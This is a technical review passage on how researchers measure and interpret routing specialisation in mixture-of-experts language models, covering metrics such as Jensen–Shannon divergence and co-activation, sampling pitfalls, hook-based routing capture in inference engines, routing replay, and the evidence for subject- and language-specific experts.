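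KL(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(c) log₂ (P(c)/M(c)) over the clusters c. The score S is 0 if the expert's mix matches the average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. Q gives every expert equal weight, so an expert with 100 tokens influences it as much as one with 100,000.

The scores can look small even when the preference is clear. In the code example, the expert receives 25% code, compared with 10% in the corpus. If the only categories are code and everything else, and Q is the corpus proportions, the midpoint is 17.5% code and the score is 0.029. Some papers instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.17 here. Gopinath and colleagues use it because it obeys the ordinary rules of geometry, so distances between different pairs of categories can be compared directly.

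Herbst and colleagues also apply the score to the tokens that an expert's output promotes. An expert can process all kinds of text and still promote a narrow set of tokens, as their bracket-closing expert does.

An expert with few tokens will differ from the average by chance. For each expert that received n tokens, Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate drawing n tokens at random in the layer's average proportions and calculate the score. They subtract the expected score of such draws, called the baseline, from the expert's real score. A standard approximation for the baseline is (C − 1)/(8n ln 2), where C is the number of clusters, provided that the counts are not too small. In a sample of a million tokens, an OLMoE expert with an average load receives 125,000. With 5,000 clusters, its baseline would be about 0.007, and the baseline for an expert with far fewer tokens would be much higher.

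*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of specialisation measures for large models, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a domain's expert loads and equal loads. This equals the maximum load entropy minus the domain's load entropy. A router that always picked the same expert would get the highest possible score in every domain, even though it wouldn't distinguish between them. The paper therefore adds a second measure, domain isolation, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one domain's loads and those of the other domains. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for domains with no experts in common, so the same router would have an isolation of 0.

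### Overlap, co-activation and saturation

A simpler way to compare two domains or documents is to list the most-used experts in each and calculate the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = (experts in both lists) / (experts in at least one list)

Two lists of eight experts that share six contain ten distinct experts, so their overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. *The Illusion of Specialization* lists the k experts with the highest average routing weight in each domain. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues instead take the smallest group of experts that accounts for a fixed share of the assignments, such as 80%.

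The two documents from the previous section show that raw overlap can be misleading. The first sent 4, 2, 1 and 1 tokens to the four experts, and the second sent 0, 2, 3 and 3. Covering 80% of the tokens takes three experts in each document, and the two lists share two of them, so the overlap is 0.5. This is the lowest possible overlap for two lists of three drawn from four experts, whereas random lists of 8 from 64 experts have an average overlap of about 0.07. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) deals with this by checking whether two classes of image share more experts than they typically share with other classes, and expressing the difference in standard deviations.

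Comparisons between experts need a base rate too. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) groups the 128 experts of one layer into eleven broad domains, and 12.8% of the 8,128 possible pairs fall in the same domain. The experts' "dominant sets", which the paper derives with sparse autoencoders, overlap by only 0.0052 on average for pairs in the same domain, but this is five times the average of 0.0010 for pairs in different domains.

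Expert co-activation measures how often two experts run on the same token:

co-activation(i, j) = (tokens that select both i and j) / (tokens that select i)

Co-activation depends on the order of the two experts. If expert i runs on 1,000 tokens and expert j runs on only 100 of those, then co-activation(j, i) is 100% but co-activation(i, j) is 10%. In OLMoE, random selection would give (k − 1)/(N − 1), or 7/63, about 11%. *OLMoE* found few strongly linked pairs within a layer and suggested that this may indicate little redundancy. That inference is weak, because two identical experts could split the same kind of token between them and never run together.

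*Cosine-Similarity Routing* instead divides by the total number of tokens. It reports a co-activation of about 0.0002 for layers that select 4 of 256 experts, and takes this as a sign that selections are largely independent. If this is an average over all pairs, it is not evidence of independence, because each token selects 6 of the 32,640 possible pairs and the average is therefore about 0.00018 for any router.

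Router saturation tracks training. It is the average proportion of a token's selected experts, at some intermediate point in training, that the finished model also selects for that token:

saturation(t) = average over tokens of (experts selected both at time t and at the end) / k

Chance is again 12.5% for OLMoE. After the first 1% of its training, saturation had reached about 60% in some layers, and after 40% of training it had reached about 80%. The measure shows when the router's choices settle, not whether they are specialised. A router that always picked the same eight experts, whatever the token, would be fully saturated throughout training. *Cosine-Similarity Routing* uses "router saturation" to mean normalised per-token entropy, although it says it follows *OLMoE*.

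Wang, Lu and colleagues measure persistence within a text as the probability that at least one expert stays selected over n consecutive tokens. This probability is surprisingly high even when routing is random. If a layer selects 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, two consecutive tokens share at least one expert about 41% of the time.

### Mutual information with a category

Mutual information can also measure how much an expert's identity reveals about the category of a token, such as its subject or part of speech. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) calculates it from a table that counts how often each expert receives each category. The mutual information equals the layer's load entropy minus the average load entropy within the categories, weighted by category size. Hash routing no longer automatically gets the maximum score, because the category has to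 predict the expert.

Gopinath and colleagues apply this measure to a small English–German model with eight experts per layer. They use 12,000 sentences and three categories of word: lexical (such as irregular past tenses), grammatical (such as regular endings) and syntactic (words that link clauses). In the layer with the strongest effect, the mutual information was 0.115. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as the paper's entropies do, the maximum for three equally frequent categories is 1.10.

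They then compared the result with three baselines. Shuffling the category labels between sentences 1,000 times gave an average score of 0.0003, and no shuffle reached the observed value. A random router scored about 0.002. An untrained router scored 0.027, roughly a quarter of the trained router's result. Words of the same category probably have similar hidden states, so even an untrained router's arbitrary matrix sorts them to some extent. The untrained router's score is far above the shuffled average, so a significant shuffling test does not show that the router learned the distinction.

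### Sampling errors

Mutual information estimated from counts is too high on average, because chance differences between categories are counted as information. If each token selects one expert, the excess is approximately (N − 1)(C − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits for N experts, C categories and n tokens. With 64 experts, 20 domains and 10,000 tokens, a router whose choices were independent of domain would have an estimated mutual information of about 0.09 bits on average.

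These formulas assume that tokens are independent, as does the random-expert baseline of Herbst and colleagues. But tokens from the same document share a topic, a style and many repeated words. Suppose a sample has 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and routing to a given expert has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same document. The 100,000 tokens then give only about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. For an expert that takes 12.5% of the tokens, the standard error rises from 0.1 to 0.75 percentage points. OLMoE has 1,024 experts over its 16 layers, so the largest share among them could easily reach 15% in a domain by chance. Shuffling or resampling whole documents, instead of single tokens, gives a more realistic margin of error.

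A margin of error calculated from the test text does not include the variation between training runs. Gopinath and colleagues trained one model on English first and then gradually added German, and trained another on a mixture from the start. By resampling their test sentences, they found that German words had reliably higher mutual information in the first model than in the second (p = 0.001). In the mixed model, the values were 0.646 for English and 0.112 for German. When they trained it again from a different random start, English fell to 0.078 and German rose to 0.213. They concluded that which language dominates depends on chance, and advised against generalising from the differences in either language. The combined score for both languages, 0.260 in the first run of the mixed model, did not show the imbalance.

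### Word frequency and the choice of categories

A few very common words make up much of any text, so an expert that mostly receives "the" and "of" is not necessarily unusual. Comparing it with the layer average, as Herbst and colleagues do, corrects for this but not for differences in word frequency between domains. An expert that receives every curly bracket and nothing else would receive a far higher share of code than of fiction, though it may be responding to the bracket and not the domain. Comparing how the router treats the same word in different domains can help check for this. Gopinath and colleagues found that their effect remained after they allowed for language and, roughly, for word frequency. They abandoned a stricter test because the frequencies were too skewed to match the groups well, and they acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of category from that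 of the words themselves.

The analyst's categories can hide specialisation as well as create it. *The Illusion of Specialization* merges the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice benchmark into nine domains, one of which combines business and law. Suppose a layer selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, and one expert receives 25% of law tokens and no business tokens. If the two subjects are equally common, that expert receives 12.5% of tokens in the merged domain, which is the chance rate. By default, the paper also measures routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, which could make routing look more similar across subjects than it is.

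Wang, Lu and colleagues found that a "knowledge" domain had the lowest or joint-lowest isolation in all five models they tested, which they attribute to its mixture of subjects. Two of their nine datasets are medical and have almost identical scores. If both use the same experts, each lowers the other's isolation, because the formula treats them as separate domains.

Herbst and colleagues regard it as an open question what counts as a domain for a language model, so they take their clusters from the model's own output vectors and repeat the analysis with between 10 and 5,000 clusters. This avoids the need for an analyst's subject labels, but the analyst still has to choose how fine the clusters should be. The clusters are not based purely on meaning, since one contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey", but also "hone".

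## What a hook on the router records and what it misses

All the statistics in the previous sections are computed from a routing record, which analysts usually make with hooks. A hook is a function that an analyst attaches to one module of a running network, and it is called every time that module runs. A hook on a router can copy the router's scores without changing the model's output.

### The procedure

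```
counts = zeros(layers, sources, phases, experts)

for each mixture-of-experts layer L:
    attach a hook to L's router that copies its output to scores[L]

for each batch of text:
    run the model
    for each layer L:
        for each token t in the batch:
            if t is padding or a special token: skip it
            chosen = select(scores[L][t])      # the model's own rule
            for each expert e in chosen:
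                counts[L, source of t, phase of t, e] += 1

remove the hooks
```

The function "select" stands for the model's method of choosing k experts from the scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes the eight highest scores, but some models use more steps.

Padding consists of dummy tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long. If a batch contains one text of 900 tokens and one of 100, padding fills 800 of its 1,800 rows, or 44%. Padding tokens tend to have similar hidden states, so they tend to go to the same experts. If the analyst counted padding tokens, those experts would look very busy.

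A model works in two phases, first reading the prompt, many tokens at once, and then generating, processing each new token in turn. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with different meanings can use nearly the same experts while the model reads them and then diverge once it starts to generate. Combining the counts from both phases would blur this difference. An engine (the software that runs the model) may also put one user's prompt and another user's half-finished answer in the same batch, so anyone counting by phase must first match the hook's rows to requests.

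In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to compare how Qwen3-30B-A3B and a second model route Hebrew and English. Their hooks copied the hidden states entering each router and multiplied them by the router's matrix, which reproduces the scores up to rounding. They ran 1,300 parallel passages through the models one language at a time, so neither language was in the other's context. Excluding padding, start and end markers and chat formatting left 100,000 to 160,000 tokens per language. As a control, they randomly split a single language's data into two halves and compared those as if they were different languages.

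For each expert, layer and language, they kept the mean probability and the share of tokens that selected the expert. These averages are enough to compare loads, but calculating co-activation or margins requires the record for each token.

A token's margin is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. In the first section's toy case, the selected experts scored 2 and 1 and the next highest score was 0.9, so the margin was 0.1. The selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the margin, so margins show which recorded choices small numerical changes would not alter.

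### Built-in recorders

The Hugging Face Transformers library has an `output_router_logits` option for many mixture-of-experts models. It returns an array of router outputs for each layer, so the analyst doesn't have to write a hook. If the values for each token already add up to one, they are probabilities, and applying the softmax again would flatten them. This would raise the toy token's entropy from 1.54 to 1.97 bits without changing the ranking of the experts.

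Inference engines built for speed usually return less than a hook on the router records. *Routed Experts Replay*, a guide for the widely used engine vLLM, describes an option that returns the selected experts' ID numbers with each response, but not their scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 50 would give arrays of 100 × 48 × 8 and 50 × 48 × 8 IDs (tokens × layers × experts selected per token). In the guide's tests, the option reduced speed by about 2%.

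SGLang, another engine, has a similar option and also lets users attach their own hooks by module name. It has a separate recorder for expert loads, and users can start it, stop it and save its data while the server is running. NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* describes the recorder's four modes.

| Method | Each token's choices | Scores and margins | Expert loads |
|---|---|---|---|
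| Hook on the router, or Transformers option | Yes, after applying the selection rule | Yes | Yes |
| Experts returned by vLLM or SGLang | Yes | No | Yes |
| SGLang recorder, `per_token` | Yes | No | Yes |
| SGLang recorder, `per_pass` | No | No | For each batch |
| SGLang recorder, `stat` | No | No | Combined over many batches |
| SGLang recorder, `stat_approx` | No | No | Approximate |

The last three modes are designed for engineers who need to know which experts are busy. An interpretability researcher can use them only if every batch contains a single kind of text, because the counts don't show which tokens they came from.

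### Storage

Recording every router score for Qwen3-30B-A3B at two bytes per score takes 48 layers × 128 experts × 2 bytes = 12,288 bytes per token. Recording only the indices of the eight selected experts in each layer, at one byte each, takes 48 × 8 = 384 bytes per token. For a million tokens, the full scores take 12.3 GB and the indices take 0.38 GB.

These figures grow with the number of experts. Kimi K3 has 92 mixture-of-experts layers with 896 routed experts each, so its scores would take about 165 KB per token. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, and recording each choice takes two bytes because one byte can distinguish only 256 experts. The choices would therefore take 2.9 KB per token.

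A reasonable compromise for Qwen3-30B-A3B is to save the nine highest scores and their expert numbers in each layer. This takes 48 × 9 × 3 = 1,296 bytes per token and preserves the margins and the routing weights. It loses the entropy over all 128 experts, but the program can calculate that during the run and save one number per layer.

Rounding can also erase small differences between recorded scores. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16, a common two-byte format, can only represent multiples of 1/128. Scores of 1.001 and 1.003 would both be saved as 1, and nobody could later tell which expert had scored higher. It is safer to apply the selection rule before rounding the scores.

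### Scores that do not match the selection

A hook on the router's matrix copies the scores before the model adds any selection bias. As described earlier, the bias displaces the top-scoring expert for most tokens in some layers of Kimi K3, so a record that ignored it would often list the wrong experts. The bias is stored with the model's weights, so an analyst can add it, but has to do so at the same step as the model. DeepSeek-V3 adds it after applying a sigmoid to the scores. Suppose two experts have raw scores of 3 and 1, and only the second has a bias, of 0.3. The sigmoid gives 0.95 and 0.73, and the bias raises the second to 1.03, so the second expert ranks first. Adding the bias to the raw scores would give 3 and 1.3, which would wrongly rank the first expert first.

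DeepSeek-V3 also uses group-limited selection. NVIDIA explains that the model organises experts into groups and restricts the choice by group, which helps to reduce traffic between machines. Suppose experts 1 and 2, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, form one group, and experts 3 and 4, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, form another. If the layer must select two experts from the group with the higher total, it selects experts 3 and 4, because their total is 1.1 and the other group's is 1.0. An analyst who took the two highest scores would record experts 1 and 3.

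If the engine can also return the expert numbers, an analyst can easily catch both errors by comparing these with the reconstructed choices for a few thousand tokens. The two should agree except where scores are nearly tied.

### Missing, stale and surplus rows

Fast engines often combine several steps into one GPU program, called a fused kernel. If expert selection happens inside the kernel, a hook on the selection step never runs. For ordinary kernels, vLLM copies the selected experts' indices after selection, and for fused ones the kernel itself writes them to a buffer.

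A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without running the Python code again, so a hook written in Python may not run on later batches. Identical counts for very different texts are a sign of this fault. According to vLLM's guide, an earlier version of its recorder returned stale data on replay. The current design gives each layer a fixed area of memory that every replay overwrites.

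A hook can also receive rows that don't belong to the text, or miss some that do. When several processors share the work, the router module on one of them may process every processor's tokens, only its own, or just a fraction of its own. vLLM's capture code distinguishes four such layouts, trims the padding, and raises an error if the row count matches none of them. A simple hook without these checks would count every row it received.

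Speculative decoding also adds surplus rows. To save time, the engine drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. Rejected drafts have passed through the experts but never appear in the answer. An ordinary hook counts them, although vLLM removes them from the record it returns.

When a prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the engine can reuse its stored results for that part. The router doesn't run again for those tokens, and vLLM records −1 in place of their expert numbers. In Python, index −1 refers to the last item in a list, so a program that doesn't filter out these entries before counting would add them all to the last expert's count.

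According to the guide, if the engine interrupts a request and resumes it later, the routing field comes back empty, with no other warning. Leaving such requests out would bias the sample if, for example, the engine interrupted long answers more often. vLLM's newer code stores routing by memory slot, so the routing for any text still in the cache survives an interruption. Published results should therefore give the engine's version and settings.

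Even a correct record of the router's choices may not match the computation. Where tokens can overflow an expert's capacity, the analyst has to log which tokens reached each expert. Some engines also copy busy experts, and a record of the slots that hold the copies would split a busy expert's load among them. DeepSeek-V3 with 32 extra copies, for example, has 288 slots for its 256 experts in each layer. vLLM's load balancer keeps a table that translates between slot numbers and expert numbers.

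### The same text in two engines

Two engines running the same weights can send the same token to different experts. The best measurements of this come from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is trained to make the successful ones more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one engine and compute the training updates with another, so they can compare the two engines' routing on the same text.

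Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, an inference engine. They then passed the same text through Megatron, a training engine. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, counting one decision per token per layer. The two engines disagreed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six layers per token on average.

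If every decision had an independent 10% chance of differing, more than 99% of tokens would have at least one decision that differed. The actual figure is 94%, which suggests that the disagreements cluster in certain tokens.

The cause is rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and different GPU programs add in different orders. The order can also depend on how many requests are in the batch, so even a single engine may not route the same input the same way twice. These differences usually stay tiny in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts layer they can flip the choice between two nearly tied experts, which changes the input to every later layer. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* points out that both implementations can be valid, so neither record is necessarily wrong.

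If each of the six differences is a single swapped expert, only 6 of a token's 384 selections change, or 1.6%, and expert loads over a large sample would hardly change. But a claim that a particular token used a particular expert, or a comparison of full routes, could easily depend on the engine.

Researchers who generate text in a fast engine and recompute its routing in Transformers, where hooks are easier to attach, don't get the routes that produced the text. SGLang has a deterministic mode designed to make results independent of the batch, but those results may still differ from another engine's.

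### Routing replay

Ma and colleagues proposed removing the disagreement by recording the experts selected during generation and reusing them in training. The training engine uses the recorded experts but calculates their weights by applying the softmax to its own scores for them.

Suppose generation selected experts 1 and 3 in the toy case, but the training engine's scores are 2, 0.95, 0.9 and −1.1. Without replay, the training engine would select experts 1 and 2. Replay makes it run experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 computed from its own scores for them, 2 and 0.9. Because the scores still determine the weights, training can continue to adjust the router.

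On the mathematics answers, replay halved the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two engines' token probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. The divergence for Qwen3-8B, a dense model from the same family, was 0.00064. Routing differences therefore account for most of the extra disagreement in the mixture-of-experts model, although the two models also differ in size. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports a reduction of about 38% in a related measure for the same mixture-of-experts model.

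Replay sometimes had a large effect on training. In one of Ma and colleagues' settings, ordinary training collapsed after 60 steps, with a best average score of 62.2 on mathematics benchmarks. With replay, it ran for all 180 steps without collapsing and reached 71.8. On a software engineering benchmark, replay raised the best score from 31.8 to 38.6. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning. In the tests in *Relax*, however, rewards followed the same path with and without replay.

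Replay is less useful when training and generation differ for other reasons. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that replay may have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, where the answers may come from an older version of the model. *PR2* (2026) adds that fixed routes can keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated router would select. *T1* (2026) notes that replay depends on the accuracy of the record, so most of the faults described above could become training errors.

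Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, prefer to let the training engine choose its own experts and to discard the answers whose routing differs most. For each answer and layer, they compare the experts' shares of the selections during generation, uᵢ, with those during training, vᵢ:

drift = average over layers of ½ Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|, summing over the N experts

The score is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two engines use entirely different experts. It can miss changes that cancel out. If one token moves from expert 1 to expert 2 and another moves from 2 to 1, both routes have changed but the score is still 0.

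By default, the method discards the 8% of answers with the highest drift, comparing only answers of similar length. In asynchronous training, it scored an average of 4.5 points higher than replay on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The comparison is not quite even, because the method was combined with a correction for differences in token probabilities and replay was not. The combination scored 5.5 points higher than the correction alone.

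### Selection and contribution

A complete and accurate record shows every expert's score, the margin and the selected experts. The routing weights can be calculated from the scores. The record doesn't include the vectors that the experts return, because the router runs before they do. It also omits shared experts. Different hidden states can produce the same scores, because the scores don't depend on every part of the hidden state.

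To measure how much a selected expert adds to the hidden state, Herbst and colleagues multiply its routing weight by the length of its output vector:

contribution = gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

In the toy case, experts 1 and 3 contribute 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 and 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, which are much closer together than their routing weights. If expert 3 returned (0, 0.02) instead of (0, 2), it would add only 0.0054 to the hidden state, but the routing record for that layer would be the same.

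This measure needs a second hook, on the experts' outputs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B each output vector has 2,048 numbers, so saving the vectors from eight experts in each of 48 layers would take about 1.6 MB per token at two bytes per number. Saving only their lengths takes 768 bytes. Fused kernels are again an obstacle, because they may add the outputs together before a hook can copy them separately. An analyst can measure a shared expert in the same way.

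An expert can make a large contribution and still have little effect on the prediction. Two experts with equal weights that return (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both make large contributions, but their outputs cancel. An update of a given length also matters less if the hidden state is already very long, and later layers may not use the direction it points in. To find out whether the prediction depends on an expert, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablating it.

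### Access

All these methods require control of the machine that runs the model. Outside users of closed models can't attach hooks, and they normally receive only text and sometimes token probabilities. Different routes can produce the same probabilities. Jin, Wang and colleagues give the example of two experts that return the same output for a token and have the same weight, so swapping one for the other leaves every probability unchanged. Claims about routing in closed models therefore depend on what the developers choose to publish.

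Developers also have a privacy reason to restrict access, because routing logs can reveal much of the text that the model processed.

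## The view that experts divide the work by subject and language

The simplest explanation of why routing differs between texts is that some experts learn to process mathematics, code or Hebrew, and the router learns to send them that kind of text. Supporters of this view claim only that a minority of experts specialise strongly in one subject or language, and that the model depends on those experts when it processes such text.

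### Differences between subjects

Early support came from the domain plots in *OLMoE*, which show what share of a domain's tokens select each expert in each layer. The share expected by chance is 12.5%. In layer 7, tokens from GitHub code and arXiv papers often go to the same experts, and expert 3 is among the three most used for books. The plots don't show what share of an expert's tokens come from each domain.

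Two other early models provide weaker evidence for this view. Mixtral's developers saw no clear division by topic. In *OpenMoE* (2024), one expert received slightly more code and another slightly more text from books, but most experts did not specialise by domain. Even two rarer programming languages, Assembly and BlitzMax, had no experts of their own. The division between natural languages was clearer.

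DeepSeek-V3's developers compared two smaller models on text from several domains. Expert loads differed more between domains in the model balanced by a bias than in the one balanced by a penalty in the training loss. A weak pattern in one model may therefore partly reflect how its developers balanced the load across its experts.

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts, so each would be selected 9.4% of the time by chance. On English books, French questions and mathematics problems, a few experts were selected far more often than this, and most showed little preference. Herbst and colleagues, who favour a rival view, also found some experts that they would call domain experts, including one in OLMoE for patent and legal citations.

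*MoEXViz* (2026), an interactive tool, compares the most-used experts in the final layer for biomedical and legal prompts. The lists differ in six of eight experts for OLMoE, two of six for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and one of two for JetMoE-8B. The comparison uses only five prompts per domain, so it is at best an illustration. Two different sets of biomedical prompts might also produce different lists.

### Differences between languages

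Languages allow a better comparison because researchers can keep the subject constant by using translations of the same text. Bandarkar and colleagues ran parallel texts in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each text and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over the tokens to get one set of proportions q for English and another for the translation, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two.

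Routing becomes more concentrated in later layers, which by itself allows larger divergences. The team therefore divided by a term that grows as the proportions become more concentrated:

normalised divergence = JS(q_English, q_other) / (log N − average entropy of the two)

In Qwen3, the divergence from English routing was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle layers for every language. The other models broadly followed this pattern, but in OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, it was clear only for languages the model handles reasonably well, such as French and Chinese.

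The more a language's routing in the middle layers resembled English routing, the better the model answered reading-comprehension questions in that language. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b's. Related languages also have similar routing, but the team found that relatedness explained only a small part of the pattern.

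Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same layer pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B and tried to identify the experts behind it. They took the most-used experts for each of ten languages and calculated

W = (selection rate in this language) / (sum of the selection rates in all the languages)

An expert is exclusive to a language if its W for that language exceeds a set threshold, and shared if its W doesn't reach the threshold for any language. For example, an expert that runs on 40% of Swahili tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of the nine other languages has a W of 0.40/0.85, or 0.47, for Swahili.

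Exclusive experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle. English and Chinese had the most. Swahili and Bengali had more than German, Spanish or French, although the model performs worse in Swahili and Bengali. Chen and colleagues infer that the stronger European languages rely on experts they share with English. The formula may exaggerate this contrast, because an expert that serves French and Spanish equally can't have a W above 0.5 for either. Swahili is less likely to be affected because it has no close relative among the ten languages.

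Bar Joseph and colleagues found that Hebrew tokens in the last layers of two models went to a much narrower group of experts than English tokens did. Japanese showed a similar narrowing in Qwen3-30B-A3B. To classify experts, they compared the mean router probability h for Hebrew with the mean e for English:

language specificity = (h − e) / (h + e)

They call an expert language-specific if the score is above 0.1 or below −0.1. This threshold is low, since an expert with a mean probability of 1.25% in Hebrew and 1% in English passes it. They counted 28 Hebrew-specific, 44 English-specific and 56 shared experts in Qwen3. But they averaged the scores over all 48 layers by expert number, and experts with the same number in different layers don't correspond to each other, so the totals aren't counts of actual experts. The layer-by-layer comparisons are more reliable, and they again show that Hebrew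 and English routing differ most in the deepest layers.

Further training on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English made routing in the two languages more alike. In Nemotron-3-Nano, the average cosine similarity between Hebrew and English expert loads rose from 0.82 to 0.96, and the average score on Hebrew benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 68.0. Qwen3's average Hebrew score rose by only about one point, and its score on one Hebrew test fell by seven points. A model can therefore improve in a language while its routing becomes less specific to that language, which counts against a simple version of the view, in which better Hebrew requires more Hebrew experts.

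### Vocabulary, script and format

Texts on different subjects use different words. *OLMoE* acknowledges that specialisation by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked. Expert 3 in layer 7, which receives so many tokens from books, specialises in family terms, which are far more common in books than in scientific papers or code. An expert shared by GitHub and arXiv specialises in measurement terms. *OpenMoE* found that some tokens go to the same few experts whatever the context. An expert can therefore look specialised in a subject merely because it receives some of that subject's common words.

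Languages often differ in script as well. Hebrew and English share few tokens, so different routing in the first layers is unsurprising. Tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into tokens, can also affect the load. If a model cuts Hebrew words into short pieces, a small set of pieces will recur constantly, and that alone may concentrate the load. Bar Joseph and colleagues list tokens per character and same-language splits among their checks, but in their limitations section they still call for future work to control explicitly for tokenisation.

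Supporters can reply that in the middle layers, the router sends English and Chinese texts to similar experts even though the texts have few tokens in common. Shared vocabulary can't explain that similarity, so routing in these layers must depend on something closer to meaning. Bandarkar and colleagues also compared English mathematics and medical text with general English. Here routing differed most in the middle layers, where it differs least between languages, though the effect was weaker. One would expect this if the middle layers processed subjects and the outer layers processed languages.

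However, the mathematics and medical texts were sets of instructions and the general text was not, so the difference could be partly one of format. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, separate format from subject. They used six models and nine groups of documents, such as multiple-choice medical questions and free-form mathematics. Their unit is the neuron within an expert. A neuron's importance for a group of texts is

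importance = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖, summing over the tokens

where p is the expert's routing weight, a is the neuron's activation and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. They selected the most important neurons in each layer for each group, at four cut-offs between 1% and 12.5%, and measured how far the selections overlapped. The table gives averages over the six models and four cut-offs.

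| Texts compared | Overlap of selected neurons |
|---|---|
| Same subject, both multiple-choice | 67% |
| Same subject, both free-form | 61% |
| Same subject, different formats | 35% |
| Different subjects, both multiple-choice | 21% |
| Different subjects, both free-form | 15% |

Format therefore matters a great deal, and subject matters more. "Subject" is a loose term here, because Chinese text counts as one. The figures in the first two rows may also be too high, because they compare different documents from the same datasets, which share a house style as well as a subject.

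Zhou and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only tokens that occur in every subject, and most of the gap between same-subject and different-subject overlap remained. This is probably the best answer to the vocabulary objection, though the same word can have different grammatical roles in different kinds of text.

These neurons are spread unevenly over the experts. In each layer, between 13% and 23% of experts had significantly more than their share of the neurons selected for one subject alone. On new documents, these experts together received a larger share of token assignments for their own subject than for other subjects. The difference ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE to 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. But these experts also contained neurons for other subjects. Zhou and colleagues conclude that specialisation by subject is real and that whole experts are too coarse a unit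 to show it clearly.

### From frequent use to stored knowledge

Even a preference that held up under every such check would only show where the router sends tokens from a subject. Some of the model's medical knowledge may be in attention, in the shared experts or in experts that run equally often on all text. Supporters need evidence about what the experts that run most often on medical text contribute before they can claim that those experts store this knowledge.

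Chaudhari and colleagues kept only the expert with the highest routing weight for each token in DeepSeekMoE and found that perplexity rose by only about 5%. The hidden state after adding that expert's output had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 with the hidden state after adding the outputs of all six experts.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both vectors include the hidden state from before the experts ran. Suppose that state has length 10, the single expert adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and the full set adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to both. The two updates have a cosine similarity of 0, but the resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99.

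The perplexity result avoids this problem. It suggests that the top expert contributes most of the routed experts' output for a given token, or that the routed experts together matter less than expected. DeepSeekMoE also has two shared experts that process every token. The result does not show that a few experts are enough for a whole subject, because the top expert changes from token to token. A thousand tokens of code could each depend on a single expert and together use all 64.

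### Changing the weights of domain experts

Supporters rely most heavily on interventions. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. Domain experts are those that the router prefers for a subject. They score each expert by

domain score = (1 − H) × A

where A is the share of the domain's tokens that select the expert and H is the average of −p log p, with p the expert's routing weight. Driver experts are those for which a small change to the router's scores most changes the model's output.

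H is meant to measure uncertainty, but it gives odd results for a single expert. With natural logarithms, H is 0.37 for a weight of 0.4 and 0.15 for a weight of 0.05. If two experts with these weights run equally often, the one with the smaller weight therefore gets the higher domain score.

Hu and colleagues then multiplied the chosen experts' router scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems.

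| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen-MoE | 81.2% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

Lowering the domain experts' weights did some harm, and lowering the driver experts' weights did more. The greater harm from lowering driver experts is not surprising, since the team chose them for their effect on the output. The harm from lowering domain experts is more relevant to the view, but the tables don't include the same change to randomly chosen experts, which might have done as much harm. Multiplying a score by 0.8 is also an unreliable way to demote an expert, because it raises negative scores. Raising the weights improved accuracy in all three models, but the reported mathematics figures are identical for domain and driver experts, so we can't tell from them which kind was responsible.

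### Promoting English experts in other languages

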